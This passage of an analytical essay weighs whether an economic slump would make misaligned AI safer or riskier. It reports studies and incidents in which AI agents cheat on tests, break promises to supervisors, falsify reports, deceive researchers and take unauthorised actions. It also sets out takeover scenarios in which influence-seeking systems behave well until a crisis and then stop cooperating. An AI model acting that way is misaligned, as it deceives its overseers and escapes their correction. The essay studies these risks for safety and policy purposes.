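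Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in a different kind of test. It gave models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they could do, never prompted them to cheat, and used another AI model to review the records. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway.

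Cheating can also spread between agents that are already running, with no further training. In Vaid's experiments, which used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company with many agents could therefore have a growing problem even if it bought no new models.

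### How training strengthens the habit

A model can cheat without any notion of what its scorer rewards. For example, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a well-known AI system that steered a boat in circles because this earned points. He contrasts this with reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for instance by declining to cheat because it expects the scorer to notice, but its good behaviour then depends on what it believes about the scorer.

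Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured whether a model sides with its grader by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the automated grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies did what the grader rewarded in their documents, the model was siding with the grader.

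The researchers needed two opposed authorities because, in early trials, when the documents described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. The researchers then could not tell whom the models were trying to please.

The team applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, an older model, all taken from one training run before any safety training. They began with trivial choices, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots favored the grader more, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

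They then tested the honesty of an early and a late snapshot from the run. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The early snapshot broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

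The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after similar training, and found no effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training or a different kind, but nobody has shown which. The o3 result is therefore strong evidence about one training run, but weaker evidence about AI training in general.

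Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Teun van der Weij and colleagues that measures the pressures that make such traits more or less common during training. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader will accept can earn it 10,000 times. With ten environments, each trick could earn reward 1,000 times, and the habit's advantage would fall from 100-fold to tenfold. In the toy model, varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

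These findings complicate the claim that alignment failures are independent of the economy. A laboratory that ran out of money early in the o3 run would have been left with the 16-point effect rather than the 78-point one. Long and varied training is expensive, so a poor economy might produce models less inclined to seek reward, as well as less capable. But a crash after training would not change the finished model, so the trait would remain.

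### Whether these faults stay small

People who expect a breakdown first can accept all of this evidence. They reply that these faults are contained and that a catastrophe would still need much more capable systems, which an economic breakdown might prevent anyone from building.

The record up to mid-2026 gives this case considerable support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected cases of agents overstepping their instructions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them the agent was also deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs. METR judged that agents were far from able to set up an unauthorised operation that could survive a serious effort to shut it down.

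Most reports from ordinary users also describe small losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 of them, and an AI classifier rated 79% as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss. It rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are presumably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly wrong answer. Users also can't report deception they don't notice.

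The July break-in at Hugging Face, which came after METR compiled its cases, weakens the reply somewhat. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Still, neither case came close to a permanent loss of control.

It is harder to tell whether small faults predict large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that they do when the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had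 seen an empty record. Cheating can therefore carry over to new tasks, but this is far from evidence that a model would seize control of a power grid.

AISI also warns, according to The Decoder, that the harm from agents' cheating could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. This is a good reason not to take comfort from low rates, but it assumes that capability will keep growing.

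Routine monitoring could have caught every incident METR collected, but only if someone had used it. Monitoring requires staff, working computers and a company that cares about the results, so the faults may be contained partly because institutions are working well.

### Where independence has been shown

These results all come from a period of very heavy investment in AI, so the claim that misalignment would persist in a depression is an inference from how misalignment arises. The inference is strong for misspecification, because the same failure appears in a calculation about test scores, in a 2-billion-parameter model and in the most expensive systems on sale, and in each case the cause is a reward that differs from what people wanted. Cheating by existing agents also doesn't depend on economic growth, as long as someone keeps running them.

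The case for instrumental convergence is less complete. An AI's incentive to keep running and gather resources would survive most economic conditions, but researchers have proved the incentive only for idealised planners and have not shown that current models have lasting goals that would make them act on it. Reward-seeking is better documented, at least in o3, but its strength seems to depend on how much training a developer can afford.

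No one has shown that a catastrophic loss of control could happen independently of the economy. It would require agents that can defeat monitors and survive a determined shutdown, and METR found none. If existing systems remain too weak for that, someone would have to pay for more capable ones. An economic breakdown could prevent that without making the misaligned systems people already use any better aligned.

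## The case that a downturn makes AI safer

A downturn could make AI safer without ending its development. It might delay AI capable of taking over long enough for researchers to solve the alignment problem first. It might also weaken AI companies long enough for governments to pass restrictions that outlast the slump. This argument is about how people would use the extra years, so someone who holds it can accept that existing systems would keep cheating through a recession.

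### Slower growth and the order of discoveries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about advanced AI, made an early version of the research argument in his 2013 essay *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" stands for friendly AI, or advanced AI with goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

He thought friendly AI would take a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last, while people could cobble unfriendly AI together from many separate pieces. Extra researchers can work on separate pieces at the same time, but they can't start on an insight until someone has had the one before it. He also thought unfriendly AI would probably gain more from raw computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and computers in both fields, so he expected it to speed up unfriendly AI more. He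 said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

Yudkowsky thought that slowing the economy on purpose would have a tiny effect and might be risky, and he did not suggest that anyone do it. He was also comparing growth of 1% a year with growth of 4%, so he was not considering anything close to a depression.

Wei Dai, one of the commenters, gave a numerical example. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and people do 10 units a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 units and people do only one a year. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both efforts by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, people have by then done only about 100 units of work on friendly AI, a twentieth of what it needs. Slower growth alone therefore doesn't get friendly AI built first, but it leaves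 more years in which something else, such as a surge of interest in safety, might change the odds. Dai accepted that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but doubted that this would make up for the lost time.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the argument relied on too many claims at once. He listed five:

- The future depends mainly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
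- This will happen soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome turns on having the right theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
- The main difficulty with that theory is that its steps have to come one after another.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how much AI work happens in parallel.

He would have given each of these claims at most a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes, and that this method would have made a moon landing look impossible. Yudkowsky has a point, and the second claim at least is much easier to accept now than it was in 2013. The third has held up less well, since most current work on misalignment concerns flawed rewards and what models learn from them, and much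 less concerns a theory of stable goals.

Christiano also argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world would therefore reach any given level of AI after fewer wars and with better-educated people in charge. Yudkowsky answered that it would also have had less time for thought. He suggested asking whether people would be better placed if the century of development up to 2013 had taken ten fewer years and ended in 2003. In that comparison, the effect of growth looks small in either direction.

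Katja Grace thought that, even if the rest of the argument was right, the effect on research would be the opposite, because economic growth should help research that has to proceed step by step. If the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a working life. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, can think during the commute. One person can then do in sequence what three people would have done side by side, before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. Her reply seems right about the hours that researchers lose to chores, but some ideas may need ten years to mature however convenient everything else becomes.

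Christiano later took a simpler position. The forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* quotes an interview in which he said that speeding up all AI progress is "roughly a wash" for the long term, because it mostly brings everything forward. Growth brings both the dangers and the remedies closer. Giving the people of 1800 the technology of 1900 would have made their century more comfortable, but nuclear weapons and arms control would presumably both have arrived a hundred years sooner.

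### What a slump would slow

A change in economic pace has no net effect on safety only if AI development and safety research speed up or slow down together, and a slump would affect them unevenly. Suppose takeover-capable AI is 100 units of work away, and alignment needs eight insights in sequence. In a boom, AI companies do 20 units a year and safety researchers have one insight a year, so the AI arrives after five years, when researchers have only five of the eight insights. If a slump halves the companies' pace but not the researchers', the AI arrives after ten years, two years after researchers have the eighth insight.

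| Pace of safety research in the slump | Insights complete when the AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | All 8, with two years to spare |
| Halved | 5 |
| Cut by three quarters | 2, with a third half done |

A slump therefore helps only if it slows safety research proportionally less than it slows capability research. In the last row, the delay leaves people worse prepared than the boom would have.

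In 2013, safety research was mostly theory, and a few salaries could have kept it going through almost any recession. Theorists would still be cheap to employ, but much of the field now runs experiments on large models, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3. These experiments need compute and access to snapshots that only the developer has, so much of this work would be at risk if the developer were short of money. The wealth of many donors to safety research also rises and falls with AI shares. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* argued that richer societies spend proportionally more on work with no short-term return, including AI safety. If so, the second or third row is more realistic than the first. The commenter thought this question needed more investigation, and it still does.

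The pace of capability research is uncertain too. Yudkowsky assumed that extra people and machines speed it up a lot, but some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Training an AI model is similar, since later computations depend on earlier ones.

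If these waiting times set the pace of AI progress, a company that lost half its budget would slow down by less than half, and a slump would delay AI by less than the example assumes. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually limited progress more, so a funding cut would probably matter for now. The waiting times would become more important once AI did the research itself and the number of "researchers" grew enormously. They might then delay dangerous AI a little even in a boom.

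The cause of a slump could matter more than its size. Another commenter on the 2013 essay pointed out that research is a very small part of the world economy, so almost any other change at the same time can outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for other changes to outweigh growth. An AI market crash is probably the scenario that best fits his argument, because it would directly cut spending on frontier development. A general recession that didn't reduce AI budgets might not improve safety at all.

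### A crash as a political opening

Even a short delay could matter if people used it to pass laws that stayed in force afterwards. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that a crash is the best chance to pass such laws. He belongs to the AI safety community but is very critical of it. He expects a crash to leave AI executives distracted and short of money, making it harder for them to resist restrictions. He also expects journalists to turn on companies they used to admire, and the public to be furious about the waste. His forecasts of a crash have varied widely, and he cut his estimate to 40% in February 2025, according to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. But he thinks even an unlikely crash is worth preparing for.

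In 2024 Ellen said he wanted to use this period to win limits on compute, a ban on scraping people's data, protection for workers, and liability for harmful products. He expected environmentalists, artists, whistleblowers and experts on disinformation to support these measures for different reasons.

Ellen gives four reasons why AI safety campaigners could not take this opportunity now. They have relied on influence inside companies and governments, and he thinks this is already failing, since OpenAI closed its team working on the alignment of very powerful AI. They talk about the risks of powerful AI, which would sound ridiculous just after AI had disappointed people. They have little experience of building agreement between groups that usually oppose each other. They also have neither the training nor the temperament for civil disobedience, which he thinks may be necessary. He proposes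 funding a movement outside AI safety.

An alternative to a crash is to wait for a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten people into action. Ellen prefers a crash because nobody can predict when an accident will happen, and because an accident that convinced everybody would mean AI was already very capable. The industry could also use an accident to raise money for supposedly safer AI.

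At least one group outside AI safety has been preparing for an AI crash. Vanderbilt University's *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes measures that Congress could take, including a new regulatory agency, utility-style rules for digital services, and an AI equivalent of Glass-Steagall, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The report's author, Asad Ramzanali, sees a crash as a significant opportunity for policy, according to Hendrix's interview with him in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026). The proposals address economic power and consumer harm and would do little directly about misaligned AI, although a new agency could take on that subject later.

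Relying on a broad coalition is generally difficult because its members would want different things, only some of which bear on alignment. A limit on compute would restrict the training of more capable systems, and it could stay in place when investment returned. Product liability would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting another team's files. Worker protections would be worth having for other reasons but would barely affect the risk of takeover. Few of Ellen's allies have an obvious reason to put a compute limit first, apart from environmentalists, who object to data centres for their own reasons.

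People who worry about an "AI winter", a long period of low investment and interest in AI, expect very different politics. They think a crash could make the people who warned about AI look foolish. Critics would say that the experts had promised human-level AI by 2030 and delivered slightly better chatbots. Legislators would see no hurry, and donors with AI shares would have less to give. But the leading companies would still want to build general AI, since several were founded to do so, and they might manage it in 2040 instead of 2030. The movement warning about AI would gain little from the extra ten years if nobody listened to it.

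Ellen largely agrees about the public mood. He also expects people to stop believing in powerful AI, so he wants a campaign that does not mention it. The main disagreement is over whether restrictions passed for other reasons would be enough. The prediction of ridicule also looks somewhat less convincing than it did a year or two ago, because campaigners could now point to the break-in at Hugging Face, a past event rather than a forecast.

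A government rescue would undo much of the plan. One reader told Ellen that Ellen had underestimated the chance of a rescue, because competition with China gives any US government a reason to support its AI companies. Ellen disagreed, but said he might change his mind if he saw funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises chip-making. A separate problem is that a company can lose most of its market value and still have political influence through good lobbyists.

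### Job losses as the force behind a ban

The philosophers who hope to turn unrest over automation into a ban on frontier research expect their opportunity when AI works too well, whereas Ellen's comes when AI disappoints. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) starts from *AI Survival Stories* (2025), in which Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a "cultural plateau", where AI stops advancing because people ban the dangerous research and enforce the ban. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest that ordinary safety work might make this less likely, because preventing small accidents leaves the public complacent. They argue that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

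Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that allowing the harm would lead to a ban. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no useful accident if a dangerous AI behaved well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss. Unions already exist in many countries and know how to organise across borders, and small businesses threatened by AI might join them. But the job losses would have to be fast. If they came slowly, some workers would find other jobs, governments would placate the rest with small concessions, and people would blame themselves for not retraining. The two philosophers therefore conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and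 oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

They admit that the plan is ethically dubious and could backfire. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, for instance, and angry voters might choose authoritarian governments that refuse to cooperate on a ban. The plan would also require one group to encourage automation while another organised the workers it hurt. It might fail if those workers found out, which is more likely now that the plan has been published in a journal.

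The most serious objection is that AI might become dangerous in the laboratory long before most employers adopt it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier AI is so expensive that investors will want profits along the way, so companies will have to sell each generation of models to pay for the next. Widespread automation would then come before the dangerous models. This is plausible as long as investors insist on early profits, but they often pay for profits they expect years later. A company could also use its best model to speed up its own research before selling it. Grace's point that AI able to replace most workers might also be able to take control applies here too. A ban at that stage would have to deal with models that already existed.

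Even so, this argument has an advantage over Ellen's. A crash is most likely if AI stalls, when new laws would have less danger to prevent. Unrest over automation would come if AI keeps improving, which is when a ban would matter most.

A ban that held for decades would give safety researchers much more time than any recession could. But the public might not distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more powerful, and might want to stop both. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would allow safety research to continue. In terms of the earlier table, the benefit of a ban depends on whether safety research keeps its pace while capability research stops.

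### A planned alternative to breakdown

Some post-growth economists also think AI would be safer in an economy that did not grow, but they want people to choose and plan such an economy. Post-growth economics rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries and puts human wellbeing and environmental limits first. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to have better values than that economy, and they suggest that its developers would be training it to pursue exponential growth.

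That last step is doubtful. Developers train AI on things like test results and people's ratings of its answers, not on GDP. In the previous section's example, a company rewards programs for passing tests, and the same failure would occur if the company were a cooperative. The economy acts more indirectly, through how hard companies compete and how much risk they accept.

Their idea of satisficing, which means aiming for enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one, is more useful. In the earlier example, a company that kept the best of 10,000 programs almost always got a cheat. Suppose it instead accepted the first program to score at least 90. About 10% of honest programs would pass, and one program in 1,000 is a cheat, so only about 1% of accepted programs would be cheats. The average real value of the accepted programs would be about 94. If the company raised the minimum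 score to 99, one accepted program in 11 would be a cheat.

Any company could adopt a rule like this today, but one that settled for 90 might lose customers to a rival that advertised 100. O'Neill and colleagues want to remove that pressure. They would turn the main AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership, or place them under national or international control, with the physics laboratory CERN as a model. They would cap the energy that data centres use, or give AI projects a "compute budget". They would also favour tools that help people with particular problems over agents that make decisions for them.

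Under the post-growth plan, frontier development might continue, but more slowly and under public direction, and governments could protect safety research while limiting everything else. Fewer agents would have access to bank accounts and power systems, which would remove some opportunities for a loss of control. A breakdown, by contrast, would cut spending on frontier development abruptly, regardless of which projects were dangerous, and spending could return as soon as investors did. It would not change what developers reward or what agents are allowed to do.

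O'Neill and colleagues have not tested their proposals on AI development or estimated how much the proposals would reduce the risk. A public laboratory in a race with another country could be as reckless as a private one. International control would help with that if the main powers joined. The plan would also need governments that can tax wealth, monitor data centres and agree on limits with their rivals. A country might lose these abilities in a serious breakdown, so a collapse could make the planned version harder to achieve.

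## The case that a downturn makes AI more dangerous

A downturn could make misaligned AI systems more dangerous by leaving society unable to recover from a failure and by taking away the money that pays for safety. This argument is compatible with a slump slowing the development of new systems, because it is mostly about the systems that already exist when the slump begins and what companies short of money would do with them.

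### Two ways of losing control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the critics of Yudkowsky's argument about slow growth, described two AI catastrophes, one gradual and one sudden. He wanted them to replace the usual picture, in which one malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In both of his scenarios, people have already handed much of the economy to AI.

The gradual failure happens because machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and a police force could lower the number by hiding its failures or discouraging complaints. Christiano expects people to notice and correct such problems for a while. But as institutions become more complex, the corrections will need AI too, and that AI will also pursue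 something easy to measure. People would really be getting richer in the meantime, so they might never all agree that things had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

This failure seems to need prosperity, or at least competition, so a long depression might well delay it. The sudden failure, by contrast, starts with how developers select systems. They try many versions and keep the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing what its developers want is a good way to get influence.

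Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because many different goals lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is one narrow target. However, training changes a system gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to fake one. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. Developers would then struggle to remove them, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless also rewards influence-seeking systems for seeming harmless.

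### Why the failure would wait for a crisis

Influence-seeking systems would behave well at first, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice, because people could still shut down any that misbehaved. An automated company might occasionally disappear with its customers' money. But Christiano thinks society will eventually depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He expects the catastrophe to come during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

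One reason is that, in a downturn, a country might for the first time be unable to recover if its AI systems stopped cooperating. Suppose influence-seeking systems run 30% of a country's essential services, and the country has enough engineers, spare equipment and manual procedures to replace 40% in an emergency. The systems keep working normally, because if they stopped cooperating, they would be replaced and lose all the influence they had gained. Then a war takes half of the engineers and equipment, and the country can replace only 20%. The same systems, with the same goals and abilities, would now do better by refusing to cooperate. They would not need to agree on a plan, as long as each could tell that the situation had changed.

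The other reason is that a crisis could start a chain of failures. It would put automated systems in conditions unlike those they trained on, and a few would go wrong. Their failures would make conditions stranger for other systems, and frightened people would make mistakes too. This might look much like any other breakdown of a complicated system, except that Christiano thinks there would still be powerful influence-seeking systems afterwards, which people probably could not get rid of.

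His examples do not include recessions, and the argument fits some kinds of economic trouble much better than others. An institutional breakdown would remove many of the people who could order a shutdown or carry it out, whereas an AI market crash would leave most of a country's engineers, courts and spare equipment in place. A crisis would also trigger nothing if it came before such systems existed. METR's finding that agents could not survive a serious effort to shut them down suggests that such systems did not exist in mid-2026.

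The o3 experiments support one premise of the argument, that a system's good behaviour can depend on what it expects to happen. But nobody has shown that o3 wanted influence or would exploit a war.

Stability might only postpone the sudden failure. Christiano also describes a version with no visible crisis, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. He thinks that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting. A long calm period could therefore leave a society with more of these systems and less awareness of the danger. One protection would be a large effort to depend less on fragile machines, though he says this might be very expensive. A society would be most able to afford it before the crisis.

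### Whether richer societies buy more safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) formalizes the claim that wealth pays for safety. It argues that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is not safe. Growth can reduce the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people more willing to pay for safety.

The model is easiest to follow in the December 2024 version. A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, whether through spending on protection or by banning risky products. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of it that they do consume. Consumption is then C = A × x. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, is

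δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α sets how fast danger grows with technology, and β sets how much a sacrifice reduces it. If β is 2, giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard by 19%. The authors assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption level and put all further gains into safety would become safer.

A poor society has better uses for its money than safety, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises as technology improves. Once people are richer, another dollar of consumption is worth little to them, and they have a more valuable future to lose. The planner then gives up increasing amounts of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution.

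The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Long-run survival is possible only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value they place on an extra dollar. Otherwise the hazard does not fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Evidence from other areas of economics suggests that the condition holds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise finds that standard models predict a "pivot to safety" as societies get richer, and that this seems consistent with data.

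In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping forward ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, going back ten years and repeating them would lower it by about 0.6 points. These effects are small, partly because 0.1% is far below what many people who worry about AI would estimate.

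Permanent stagnation would be much worse. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%, and it falls towards zero over longer periods. A collapse that returned the world to 1924 would lower the risk for a time, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the last century again.

The effect of a temporary slump depends on whether it reduces wealth alone or technology as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the two as one variable, so their model covers only a shock that reduces both. The table keeps their equations and parameter values but adds a case in which income falls and the dangerous technology remains.

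| Brief shock | Hazard if society was spending nothing on safety | Hazard if it was already spending |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and income both fall by 20% | 20% lower | About 5% higher |
| Income falls by 20%, technology stays | Unchanged | About 9% higher |

A depression would look more like the bottom row, because people who lose their jobs still know how to build AI. The last column is probably more realistic too. The simulation assumes that nobody sacrifices anything for safety until the hazard peaks, which the paper itself calls unappealing and is plainly not true of AI. So the model gives some support to the view that a slump is dangerous, although the increase in danger is modest.

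It supports that view less well if the danger comes from creating new technology rather than from having it. Training the first AI able to take control is arguably a danger of this kind. In that case complete stagnation is the safest path, because nobody carries out the dangerous experiment. If people will carry it out eventually, doing it sooner may make no difference. Faster growth increases this kind of danger if running many experiments at once is disproportionately risky, according to a passage from the current paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. The newsletter nevertheless advises executives to outrun risk. That advice goes further than the paper, whose 2024 version states that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies and that its results concern speeding up everything together.

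The planner is also a strong assumption, because no single person decides how much the world gives up for AI safety. A commenter in a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries will spend on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. If so, growth might not improve safety much, and losing it might not add much danger. The authors accept that bad policy can overturn their conclusion, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, could be such a failure.

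### A release that OpenAI gave up

Companies do sometimes pay for safety, at least in good times. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

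OpenAI was well placed to bear the cost of shelving the model. It had already paid for the training, and the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which was also where its faults would have mattered most. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, followed in November. The decision may have cost OpenAI little more than a month or two of extra sales.

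A company short of cash might release a flawed model that a healthy company would hold back. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing the model now would bring in $2 billion but carry a 10% chance of an accident that later costs the company $30 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, so a healthy company would do better financially to wait. But if the company has debts due and could borrow only on terrible terms, each dollar today might be worth two dollars later. The sales would then be worth $4 billion to it, more than the expected loss, and it would do better financially to release the model.

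Bankruptcy law strengthens the temptation. If the shareholders' stake is worth only $10 billion, they cannot lose more than that, and a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 billion. The other $20 billion falls on creditors and victims. Shareholders in a nearly bankrupt company may therefore have less to lose from an accident than shareholders in a rich one.

The example leaves out some reasons for a company that is short of money to be careful. Its managers might think it could not survive a scandal, and its customers might leave at the first sign of trouble. We can't tell from OpenAI's decision whether these reasons would prevail, because it was one company's choice, made when it had other models to sell.

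### What companies cut when money is short

Economists have measured the effect in other industries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work.

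This could have other explanations. A bad manager might both run up debts and let people get hurt. So they also looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies with a lot of debt about to fall due.
- During the 2000s oil prices swung widely, changing how much money oil companies could give to their other businesses.

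In each case, companies with more money had fewer injuries than similar companies with less. One standard deviation of extra cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. The test based on the credit crisis gave the largest figure but was the least reliable, because injuries in the two groups were already following different trends. The oil test covered workplaces belonging to only 19 companies. Still, tests based on three unrelated events would be unlikely to agree by chance.

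Environmental spills follow a similar pattern. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that one standard deviation more cash flow was associated with about 2% fewer spills in the same year and about 3% fewer in the next. Spills caused by operators' mistakes responded to cash flow in the same year, while those caused by equipment failure responded later, presumably because neglected machines take time to break. The effects of the tax cut and the credit crisis on spills were larger but less precisely estimated, and appeared only in the second and third years.

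If AI companies behave the same way, some of the harm from a funding crisis could come after it ended. Overworked staff might miss a warning within weeks, but an outdated monitoring system might not fail until companies started building again.

Earlier research summarised by Cohn and Wardlaw found that airlines had more accidents when their operating margins were lower. Debt seemed to matter only for airlines that owed more than they owned. Airlines in financial distress also mishandled more baggage and were late more often. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened for ordinary workers when creditors intervened after a company broke the terms of a loan. This finding could become relevant to AI companies and data centres that depend heavily on borrowing.

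In contrast to the other evidence, one older study found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though it had a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries. A slump also reduces demand as well as cash, which is a more important complication.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects in American metal mines. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, injuries per worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Stopping work for training or repairs costs more when the metal is valuable, and this outweighed the safety benefit of having more money. To isolate that benefit, the paper uses mines whose parent company also mined other metals. A 1% rise in the price of those metals gave the company more cash without making the mine's own output more valuable, and it reduced the mine's injuries by 0.021%.

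This suggests that an ordinary slump, in which customers lose interest, might make companies more careful. The dangerous combination would be a shortage of money while demand stayed high. CitriniResearch's imagined crisis partly fits this description, because employers keep buying AI to save on wages while credit markets seize up. A developer that could not borrow but had customers waiting would have less money for safety and a strong reason to rush.

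I would not apply these percentages directly to AI. The studies mostly concern frequent accidents, which companies know a good deal about preventing. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic AI failures or knows how much a given amount of safety spending reduces the risk of them. The studies are better evidence about managers, who seem to cut safety spending when money is short because its benefits are slow and hard to see. The benefits of AI safety work are also slow and hard to see, probably more so.

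### Poorer developers also build less

The model Cohn and Deryugina use to explain their results also contains the main objection to this argument. In it, a company short of funds cuts investment in both safety and production. An AI company in financial trouble would presumably test each of its AI systems less, but it would also train fewer of them.

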